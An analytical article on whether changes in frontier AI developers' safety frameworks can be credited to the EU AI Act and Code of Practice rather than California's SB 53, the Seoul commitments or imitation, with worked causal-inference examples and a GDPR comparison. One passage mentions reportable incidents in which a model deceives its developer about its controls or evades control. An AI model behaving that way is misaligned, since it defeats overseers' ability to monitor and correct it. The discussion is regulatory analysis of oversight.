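# Attributing changes in frontier AI developers' practice to EU rules rather than other pressures

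## The rules and pressures acting on frontier developers at the same time

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2025 the largest have rewritten their safety policies, added new categories of risk to them, and published documents explaining how they comply with the law. Possible reasons include the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), California's SB 53, the voluntary promises that many of these companies made in connection with a 2024 summit in Seoul, informal industry norms, and the habit of copying competitors.

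Safety frameworks, in which developers say how they will assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models, show why it is hard to attribute a practice to EU rules. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to having a framework, but California's SB 53 has also required large developers to publish one since 1 January 2026, and sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish one by February 2025. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

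Judging how much EU rules have changed developers' practice requires comparing what developers did with a counterfactual that nobody can observe directly, namely what they would have done if the rule in question had not existed.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when companies apply the EU standard worldwide because a product that meets it is acceptable everywhere, and de jure when other governments model their own laws on EU law.

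*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises the conditions that Bradford's theory sets for the effect. The EU needs an exceptionally large consumer market, regulators able to do their work, and an inclination to set high standards. The market must also be inelastic, meaning that producers cannot easily take their business elsewhere. Finally, supply must be non-divisible, meaning that it is cheaper for a company to apply one standard everywhere because separating what it sells in the EU from what it sells elsewhere is too difficult or expensive.

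Frontier models only partly meet the last condition. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that training a frontier model costs so much that developers are unlikely to build different models for different jurisdictions. A safeguard trained into the model therefore tends to reach customers everywhere. However, a company can write a report about the model for one regulator and send it to nobody else. The theory therefore predicts wider effects on testing and safeguards than on paperwork.

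The EU's regulatory capacity was weak at first. In July 2025 the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for monitoring developments at the frontier.

Assessments differ on how demanding the EU standard is. CSET judged that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 Oxford study that found a great deal of alignment between the code's measures and the policies companies had already published. Both can be right, because a company may have a policy on every topic the code covers and still do much less on each than the code requires. How far the code exceeds existing practice matters for attribution,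 because the code had little to change where it codified what companies were already doing.

Some writers doubt that the Brussels effect is the right model. In August 2025, Crum predicted from the content of the AI Act and the nature of the technology that the Act would work more like "experimentalist governance", in which jurisdictions facing the same uncertainty watch one another and copy selectively, with no central rule-setter. CSIS, covering developments up to June 2026, argues that the American and European rules coevolved, and its evidence is largely that some of the same people were involved in both. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning researcher, supported an earlier Californian bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the EU code and co-wrote the report that preceded SB 53. This overlap is decent evidence against a simple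 de jure effect, but it is much less relevant to the de facto effect, because rules with shared origins can still differ in what they make a company do.

### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission, but its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied only since 2 August 2025. Article 53 of the Act requires all providers of these models to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

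Models with systemic risk attract further duties. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing power, and the Commission can also designate models itself. Under Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the provider must:

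- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The duty to have a safety framework comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Article 55 does not mention such a framework. Developers may sign the Code as a recognised way to show compliance, and the Commission says signatories get less administrative burden and more legal certainty. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", but the Act uses that phrase for compliance with harmonised European standards.

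The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of them. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, turns Article 55's four broad duties into detailed procedures. A signatory writes a framework with measurable risk tiers and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Within five business days of confirming the framework, it gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation.

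For each model, the signatory also sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, the signatory updates the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The signatory has to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

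Enforcement began a year after the duties took effect. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order mitigations, restrict or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that before then the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which it still treats as its first tool. Companies that changed their practice in that first year therefore did so under a legal duty but without an immediate threat of a fine.

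Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It did not change the start date of the model duties or the wording of Article 55.

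### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories. Eight of them had also made the Seoul commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other thirteen are ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. When the Commission confirmed the Code on 1 August 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had refused to sign.

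The AI Act binds frontier developers whether or not they sign the Code. Under the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Meta must therefore satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means", and so must xAI on transparency and copyright. Comparing signatories with Meta may isolate some of the effect of signing the Code, but it cannot isolate the effect of EU law as a whole, because the Act applies to every large developer on the EU market.

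### SB 53 and the state laws that followed

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Some companies abbreviate it TFAIA. It covers "frontier developers", defined as those who have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

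Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers are above the threshold. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models over 10^26 operations, from xAI and OpenAI. But the statutory threshold applies to the computing power a developer has used or intends to use, including for later fine-tuning, and the developer knows that figure far better than anyone else.

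A large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website, follow it, review it at least once a year, and post any material change within 30 days with a justification. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the technical document that developers already release with a model, can serve as this report. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months.

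All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and a large developer is also liable if it breaks its own framework. This makes the framework's commitments enforceable, which gives the company a reason to promise less.

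SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than the EU's idea of systemic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
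- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois also passed laws, both of which Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, says SB 53 inspired. However, New York's legislature had passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds but set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, where California allows 15 days. Illinois SB 315 keeps the 15-day deadline but requires outside evaluation, which California's legislators had added to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster,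 July 2026). Both laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). They can hardly have caused a change in 2025, but a company revising its framework late in 2026 had reason to take them into account too.

### Voluntary commitments, industry norms and imitation

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, are the oldest of the main pressures. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first sixteen companies to make them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. More joined later, and CSIS puts the total at 20. Meta made the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the Code, so its framework is not by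 itself evidence of the Code's effect.

These Seoul commitments go beyond publication. A company agrees to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come to them. In the extreme, it agrees not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold. No regulator enforces the commitments, and a company that breaks them risks only its reputation.

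Other voluntary norms are harder to date. Companies had their own policies before the Seoul summit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practice, in 2023. The Dumfries House Principles date only from December 2026, too late to account for the earlier changes. The US government has opposed state regulation while building its own voluntary arrangements. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all had agreements with a federal centre to test their models, and a June executive order set up a voluntary scheme for access before release. A company might expand its testing to satisfy the US government and later describe the result to the AI Office.

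Imitation is the hardest cause to isolate, partly because the rules encourage it. Signatories of the Code must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If one company adds a useful procedure and the others adopt it, they may be copying a rival, complying with the rules, or both.

Influence also runs from companies to lawmakers. In 2025, while the state bills were under discussion, Anthropic published a transparency framework and explicitly offered it as a model for legislation. The Code's drafters revised their text over several rounds with feedback from providers. When a company's policy closely matches a rule, the rule may therefore have drawn on the policy.

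### The calendar

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments | Voluntary |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force; no model duties yet | EU law |
| 7 January 2025 | SB 53 introduced in California | State bill |
| February 2025 | Paris summit; deadline for the Seoul frameworks | Voluntary |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | State bill |
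| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes the Code | EU, voluntary to sign |
| 1 August 2025 | Commission confirms the Code and names its first signatories | EU, voluntary to sign |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties begin for new general-purpose models | EU law |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | State law |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | State law |
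| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | State law |
| June 2026 | US executive order on voluntary access to models before release | Voluntary |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | State law |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus enters into force; model duties stay in place | EU law |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the model duties | EU law |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Voluntary |
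| 1 January 2027 | New York and Illinois laws take effect | State law |

The overlap is greatest in the summer of 2025. SB 53 was signed less than twelve weeks after the Code was published, and companies could read drafts of both well before they were final, so a framework revised the following winter could be a response to either.

### What the three sets of rules require

Dates alone will often not separate the causes, so attribution has to rely heavily on what the rules say. A distinctive requirement is a duty, category or wording found in only one of the competing rules, so its appearance in a company document is evidence of that rule's influence. In the comparison below, "the Code" means its Safety and Security chapter.

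| Duty | The Code | SB 53 | Seoul commitments | Overlap or distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes; unredacted copy to the AI Office | Yes; published on the developer's website | Yes; published by February 2025 | Overlap |
| Risk thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Describe thresholds and how they are assessed | Define intolerable risk | Overlap; measurable tiers distinctive of the Code |
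| Forecast of when a model will pass the next tier | Yes | No | No, but monitor how close models are | Distinctive of the Code |
| Named risks | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | CBRN, evading control, autonomous cyberattack or serious crime | None; "severe risks" | Manipulation distinctive of the Code; autonomous crimes such as theft distinctive of SB 53 |
| Decision to stop | Proceed only if risk is acceptable | Follow one's own framework | Do not develop or deploy above thresholds | Code and Seoul overlap |
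| Report on each model | Detailed Model Report to the AI Office | Public transparency report with summaries | Report capabilities and limitations publicly | Partial overlap; evaluation samples and six-month updates distinctive of the Code |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Disclose how far they took part | Consider their results as appropriate | Partial overlap; requirement distinctive of the Code |
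| Revising the framework | Assessment at least yearly; changelog | Yearly review; changes and reasons public within 30 days | Explain changes publicly | Overlap; 30-day deadline distinctive of SB 53 |
| Risks from internal use | Within the general risk assessment | Regular summaries to a state office | Not separately addressed | Summaries distinctive of SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Initial report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | None | Duty overlaps in the two laws; shorter deadlines distinctive |
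| Security of model weights | Goal naming the threat actors; listed measures | Describe cybersecurity practices | Invest in safeguards | Overlap; stated security goal distinctive of the Code |
| Whistleblowers | Protections listed as examples of good culture | Binding protections and an anonymous channel | None | Anonymous channel distinctive of SB 53 |

Columns for the New York and Illinois laws would mostly repeat the SB 53 column. The laws differ from SB 53 mainly in New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's compulsory audits. A reference to either requirement in a company document would be evidence against attributing a change to California or the EU.

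Much of what is distinctive about the Code appears in documents that developers send to the AI Office, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to post their frameworks on a public website, along with every material revision and the reasons for it. California's influence will therefore be easier to see in public documents than the EU's, regardless of which was stronger.

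## What would show that an EU rule caused a change

The causal effect of an EU rule on a developer is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done had the rule not existed:

effect = practice with the rule − practice without the rule

The first quantity is at least partly on record, but the counterfactual is not, because the AI Act was in force throughout 2025 and 2026 for every frontier developer selling in Europe. Medical researchers get around this problem by giving a drug to a random half of a large group and using the other half as the counterfactual, but the EU did not choose at random which developers the AI Act would bind.

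A developer's earlier practice is a poor guide to what it would have done without the rule, because the practice might have changed anyway. Anthropic made a version of this point in a letter supporting California's SB 53. The letter appears in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a hearing on 11 September. Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", but that without it developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". If Anthropic was right, SB 53 could have a large effect on a company whose practice never visibly changed, and a before-and-after comparison would miss it. Such a comparison could miss an effect of the Code for the same reason.

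### Documents and conduct

The answer also depends on whether "practice" means what a developer writes in its safety framework or the tests it runs, because either can change without the other. SB 53 leaves developers a lot of room to change only the framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A large developer is liable if it breaks its own framework, so the framework can constrain later conduct, but only where it promises something specific.

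The committee also warned that the documents companies release with their models vary so much in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others. Anyone who measures the EU's influence by counting new sections in company documents could be misled in the same way.

Better evidence of conduct would include how many evaluations a company ran, how long outside testers had access before release, and whether the company delayed or restricted a launch because of the results. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, analyses a version of California's bill that would have required developers to publish the time and extent of outside testers' access. The September version required only a summary of how far outside evaluators took part. Lawmakers also replaced public posting of assessments of internal use with confidential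 summaries sent to a state office. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the yearly reports due from 2027 will contain only anonymised totals. Even California's effect is therefore much easier to see in companies' documents than in their conduct.

### Four substitutes for the counterfactual

Researchers who cannot observe what developers would have done without an EU rule can still use four kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead: the timing of the change, requirements distinctive to the rule, differences in how exposed developers are to it, and the reasons developers give.

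When a change comes soon after a rule, the rule may have caused it, but so may other events in the same months, including some unrelated to law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted two company documents from before the Code's publication. In one, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. In the other, from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross its high-risk threshold for biology in the near future. Stronger safeguards in the summer of 2025 may therefore have been a response to the companies' own test results, even where they coincided with the Code.

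Distinctive requirements can help identify which rule caused a change when dates cannot. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described one of the duties in his California bill, SB 53, as a world first. Developers must report incidents in which a model deceives them about how well its controls are working, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A company policy containing that duty would be good evidence of California's influence, provided Wiener's office was right that no other law had it, which depends on how many other laws somebody has checked. Even then, a company that had already decided to track deceptive behaviour might borrow the statute's wording to describe its decision, in which case the law changed little beyond the text of the policy.

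Comparing developers that a rule affects to different degrees comes closest to an experiment, because the less affected ones may show what the rest would have done without it. Among the large developers, the main such difference is whether they signed the Code. But signing was voluntary and required fewer changes from companies that already did most of what the Code required, so signatories may look more careful only because careful companies chose to sign. Deadlines also differ between models from the same developer, since models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have two extra years to comply. Comparing a developer's older and newer models holds the company fixed but not capability, and a more capable model would probably have received more testing anyway.

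Developers' own explanations are the most direct evidence, but also the most self-interested. In an interview for KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the transparency that SB 53 would require as "something that Anthropic actually already does". Taken literally, this means the law changed little at Anthropic, at least in the short run. Amodei was arguing for the bill at the time and had reason to present it as easy to comply with, but his claim can be checked because Anthropic had already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models. Often no such check is possible. A company that wants to please the regulator may credit a law with a change it had planned anyway, and one that wants to please customers may present compliance as its own initiative.

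### Comparing developers

Difference-in-differences is the standard statistical method for exploiting differences in exposure. It compares the change among those a rule reached with the change among those it did not. Applied to the Code, the estimate would be:

D = (S₁ − S₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

Here S is the average for signatories and N the average for non-signatories, with 0 meaning before the Code and 1 after. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signatories followed an average of four out of ten recommended testing practices before the Code and seven after it, while non-signatories went from three to five. Signatories gained three practices and non-signatories gained two, so the estimated effect of signing is one additional practice.

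Subtracting the non-signatories' change from the signatories' change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as more capable models or a new Californian law. This works only if, without the Code, signatories would have changed by the same amount as non-signatories did, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. The two groups may start at different levels.

Researchers usually test this assumption by checking whether the groups changed in parallel for several years before the rule. Little history is available to check here, because the Code was published only about five months after the deadline for the Seoul frameworks.

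The small number of developers is an even bigger obstacle. A realistic study would have around a dozen, with only a few non-signatories, so one company's decisions can greatly change the result. If one of the three non-signatories in the invented example had added three fewer practices, the group's average gain would have been one instead of two, and the estimated effect of signing would have doubled. The usual formulas for statistical uncertainty are also unreliable in groups this small.

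The non-signatories are also an imperfect comparison group because the AI Act binds them too, so the method can at best estimate the effect of signing the Code. If they also copy what signatories do, the gap between the groups shrinks and the estimate falls. If the Code had spread a practice to every developer, the estimate would be zero.

A second invented example shows how fragile the evidence is. Suppose six of nine developers sign the Code, and six of the nine adopt a certain practice. If adoption had nothing to do with signing, every set of six adopters would be equally likely. There are 84 such sets, and only one consists of exactly the six signatories, so a perfect match would arise by chance with probability p = 1/84, or about 1.2%. Most researchers would consider such a match striking.

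If one signatory does not adopt the practice and one non-signatory does, a match this close would not be unusual by chance. Any of the six signatories and any of the three non-signatories could be the exceptions, which makes 6 × 3 = 18 possible sets. The p-value is the probability of a match at least this close, so it also includes the perfect match. These two companies' decisions therefore raise p from 1/84, or about 1%, to 19/84, or about 23%.

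Even the perfect match is weaker evidence than it looks. A researcher who checked twenty unrelated practices, each adopted by six of the nine, would have about a 21% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. A low p-value is also evidence only against coincidence, so cautious companies may still have both signed the Code and adopted the practice because they were cautious.

### Tracing one decision

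With so few companies, studying one decision closely often makes more sense. In process tracing, a method from political science, researchers reconstruct the steps between a suspected cause and an outcome, then look for the evidence each step should have left. Two of its tests are especially useful here.

A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to remain viable. Suppose a developer's framework forecasts when its models will reach the next risk tier, as the Code requires. If the Code caused the developer to add the forecast, the developer must have added it after it could have known about the requirement. If the forecast predates every draft containing the requirement, the hypothesis fails the test and the Code is ruled out as the reason for introducing the forecast. Passing the test proves little, because many changes with other causes also came after the drafts.

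Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a causal claim, while failing it barely weakens the claim. The claim would pass if an internal memo showed that staff proposed the forecast because the Code required it. The lack of a public memo like this is almost no evidence against the claim, since companies rarely publish their internal discussions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, describes how tobacco companies publicly emphasised doubt about the harms of smoking after their own research had confirmed them. That evidence came out only decades later, through litigation.

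Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a hypothesis depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose a signatory rewrote its framework in early 2026, and an observer starts out 40% confident that it would not have done so without the Code. The main alternative is that SB 53 would have been enough. The probabilities in this example are invented.

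| What the new framework contains | Probability if the Code made the difference | Probability if the rewrite would have happened anyway | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yearly review, which both the Code and SB 53 call for | 90% | 80% | 43% |
| A forecast of when models will reach the next risk tier, which only the Code requires | 60% | 5% | 89% |

For the yearly review, the calculation is:

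(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 43%

The observer learns almost nothing from the yearly review, because a company following only SB 53 would probably have included one too. For the forecast, the same calculation gives 0.24 / 0.27, or about 89%. Ten shared clauses would provide little more information than one, because a company that follows one of SB 53's requirements will usually follow the others.

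A missing forecast can also be evidence. On these numbers, finding no forecast in a framework would lower the observer's confidence that the Code was responsible from 40% to 22%. But a signatory may include the forecast in the copy it sends to the AI Office and leave it out of the public version. If the public version had only a 20% chance of including the forecast even when the Code was responsible, finding none would lower the observer's confidence only to 36%.

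### Overdetermination, anticipation and reverse influence

A change is overdetermined when two or more causes were each enough to produce it. If either the Code or SB 53 alone would have led a company to publish a framework, removing just one of them would not have stopped publication. By the counterfactual test, neither rule then made a difference, even though the company might have published nothing if both had been absent.

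OpenAI regarded the two sets of rules as similar. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer urged California to accept other frameworks as a route to compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025). According to PYMNTS, a business news site, he wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California" and proposed presuming that its signatories complied with the state's rules. He was lobbying to avoid duplicate obligations, so he had reason to stress the similarities. Still, if a company saw the rules this way, the question of which one caused a shared practice may have no useful answer. It is better to ask what the company would have done without either rule, and whether the earlier rule brought the change forward. The AI Act's model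 duties began five months before SB 53 took effect, so if both would have produced the same document, the EU's effect might have been to produce it five months sooner.

Anticipation is a response to a rule before it applies. Companies could prepare from drafts, so a study comparing practice before and after 2 August 2025 would count early preparations in the "before" period and understate the rule's effect.

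Drafts can sometimes show that a company acted in anticipation of a law, because they differ from the final text. The July version of SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the September version lowered the figure to 50. A company policy from that August with a threshold of 100 would suggest that its writers were working from a pending bill. It would not show which bill, because New York's threshold was also 100 until the state later made the same reduction, according to CSIS.

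Reverse influence occurs when rule-makers copy what companies already do. SB 53 is a well-documented case. On 7 July 2025 Anthropic published its proposed transparency framework, which mentioned a revenue threshold of $100 million. Nine days later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out an amendment adding the same threshold to the bill, and cited Anthropic. The committee also added a duty to disclose capability thresholds, after observing that developers already used them everywhere. These are the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need more safeguards. The Code's drafters also drew on existing company frameworks.

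Anticipation and reverse influence can look identical because in both cases the practice appears before the law. The best way to tell them apart is to check whether the company had adopted the practice before the first public draft. A rule that copies existing practice can still matter, because it may force slower companies to adopt the practice or stop early adopters from dropping it. Evidence of the rule's effect should therefore come mainly from companies that lacked the practice and from times when early adopters had a reason to drop it.

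### Whether the EU shaped SB 53

EU rules can also influence companies indirectly, through other laws. If EU rules shaped California's SB 53, and SB 53 then changed what companies did, part of SB 53's apparent effect is due to the EU. Treating the two laws purely as rival explanations would then understate the EU's total influence. There is a precedent for this kind of influence. Crum cites research finding that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, inspired California's 2018 privacy law.

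The most direct evidence that the EU AI Act influenced SB 53 comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which wrote in July 2025 that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". SB 1047 was Wiener's stricter bill of 2024, which Newsom vetoed. The Working Group was the panel of experts that Newsom convened after the veto, and its report was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

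The "draws inspiration" sentence is about which developers the law covers and how easily the state can revise that definition. The committee quoted a passage in which the Working Group cited the AI Act as an example of flexibility. The Act sets a default computing threshold, but regulators can also consider other measures, such as a model's number of users, and a scientific panel can flag risky models that fall below the threshold. The July version of SB 53 gave California's Attorney General a comparable power to redefine the covered developers from 2027, taking account of thresholds in international standards. By September lawmakers had removed that power, and the state's Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still repeated the sentence in its September analysis, although the provision it described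 best had been removed.

A second route of EU influence on SB 53 runs through the Working Group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which refers to the AI Act on training data, risk disclosure and whistleblowers. The report also advises California to harmonise new transparency rules with those of other jurisdictions where appropriate, so that companies do not have to duplicate work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) traces SB 53's "trust but verify" approach to the California report. But the EU was one of several influences on the Working Group, which also cited the Seoul commitments and SB 1047 and considered the existing rules incomplete. Its report was in turn one of several influences on the bill.

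The committee's two analyses make it possible to compare the sources of individual provisions:

| Provision | Source or parallel that the committee identified | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold of 10^26 operations | SB 1047; ten times the AI Act's figure | Kept |
| Power to redefine the covered developers | AI Act, SB 1047 and the Working Group | Reduced to recommendations |
| Revenue threshold | Anthropic's transparency framework | Raised from $100 million to $500 million |
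| Disclosure of capability thresholds | Existing company practice | Kept |
| 24-hour reports of imminent danger | New York's bill, with its 72-hour deadline | Kept |
| Independent audits | The Working Group, New York's bill and SB 1047 | Removed |

The EU appears as a source only for the power that lawmakers removed. CSIS traces the computing threshold in most state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The AI Act's negotiators also used that order as a benchmark, so on the threshold the US influenced the EU.

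Senator Scott Wiener's account of SB 53 did not mention the EU. At the September hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he traced the bill to SB 1047, its veto, the Working Group and negotiations with stakeholders, and stressed that the large companies had already committed to safety measures. His office's press release mentioned the AI Act only to contrast the Act's private filings with SB 53's public ones. His team clearly knew the EU's approach and deliberately departed from it on this point. Lawmakers also did not take up OpenAI's proposal. The September bill allowed the state to recognise equivalent federal rules, but not the Code.

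California would very probably have passed something like SB 53's central duties without any EU rules. The most important evidence is that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed more than nine months before the Commission published the Code, would already have required developers to have safety protocols. Most of the changes that SB 53 caused should therefore be attributed to California. This is less certain for the law's finer details, because committee analyses list only the sources that staff chose to cite, and people such as Rishi Bommasani, who worked on both the Code and the California report, could have carried ideas across without anyone recording their origin.

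## The GDPR: an earlier EU law whose effect abroad was measured

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to collect personal data, and people have rights over their data, including the right to have it deleted. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Researchers could partly separate the GDPR's influence abroad from other causes because it took effect on a single day and covered a huge number of websites, but not all. It applies to websites run from the EU and to websites elsewhere that target people in the EU. It does not apply when both the website and its users are outside the EU, so the GDPR did not require any changes those sites may have made in May 2018.

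### Trackers on 110,000 websites

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, used this boundary to look for a Brussels effect. When a browser loads a web page, it usually also sends requests to servers belonging to other companies, such as advertisers, which can use the requests to track the visitor. Anyone who loads the page can record these requests.

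The researchers followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using a public archive that visits home pages about twice a month. They sorted the sites by the owner's location and by the likely audience, inferred from country domains, language and traffic. For each group they estimated the sudden change when the GDPR took effect, after allowing for each site's usual level and the group's existing trend. They separately counted the outside domains that set cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser later.

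| Website owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in outside domains setting cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is the evidence for a Brussels effect. The estimated fall of 2.2% has a narrow 90% confidence interval, from 2.0% to 2.4%, but it is small. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so it amounts to one fewer domain for every three sites.

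The effect was also temporary. The number of outside domains had been growing for years, and this group's average rose from 15.3 before the GDPR to 15.7 after it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the GDPR increased tracking. Cookie use stayed lower for longer on sites that the law covered, but on sites outside its scope it had returned to its earlier level by October 2018.

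If something other than the GDPR reduced tracking everywhere in May 2018, the sites outside the law, where tracking fell 2.2%, are a control group. The difference-in-differences estimate of the GDPR's effect on EU sites with EU audiences is then 7.6 − 2.2 = 5.4 percentage points. But if the sites outside the law were also responding to the GDPR, this subtraction removes part of the law's effect.

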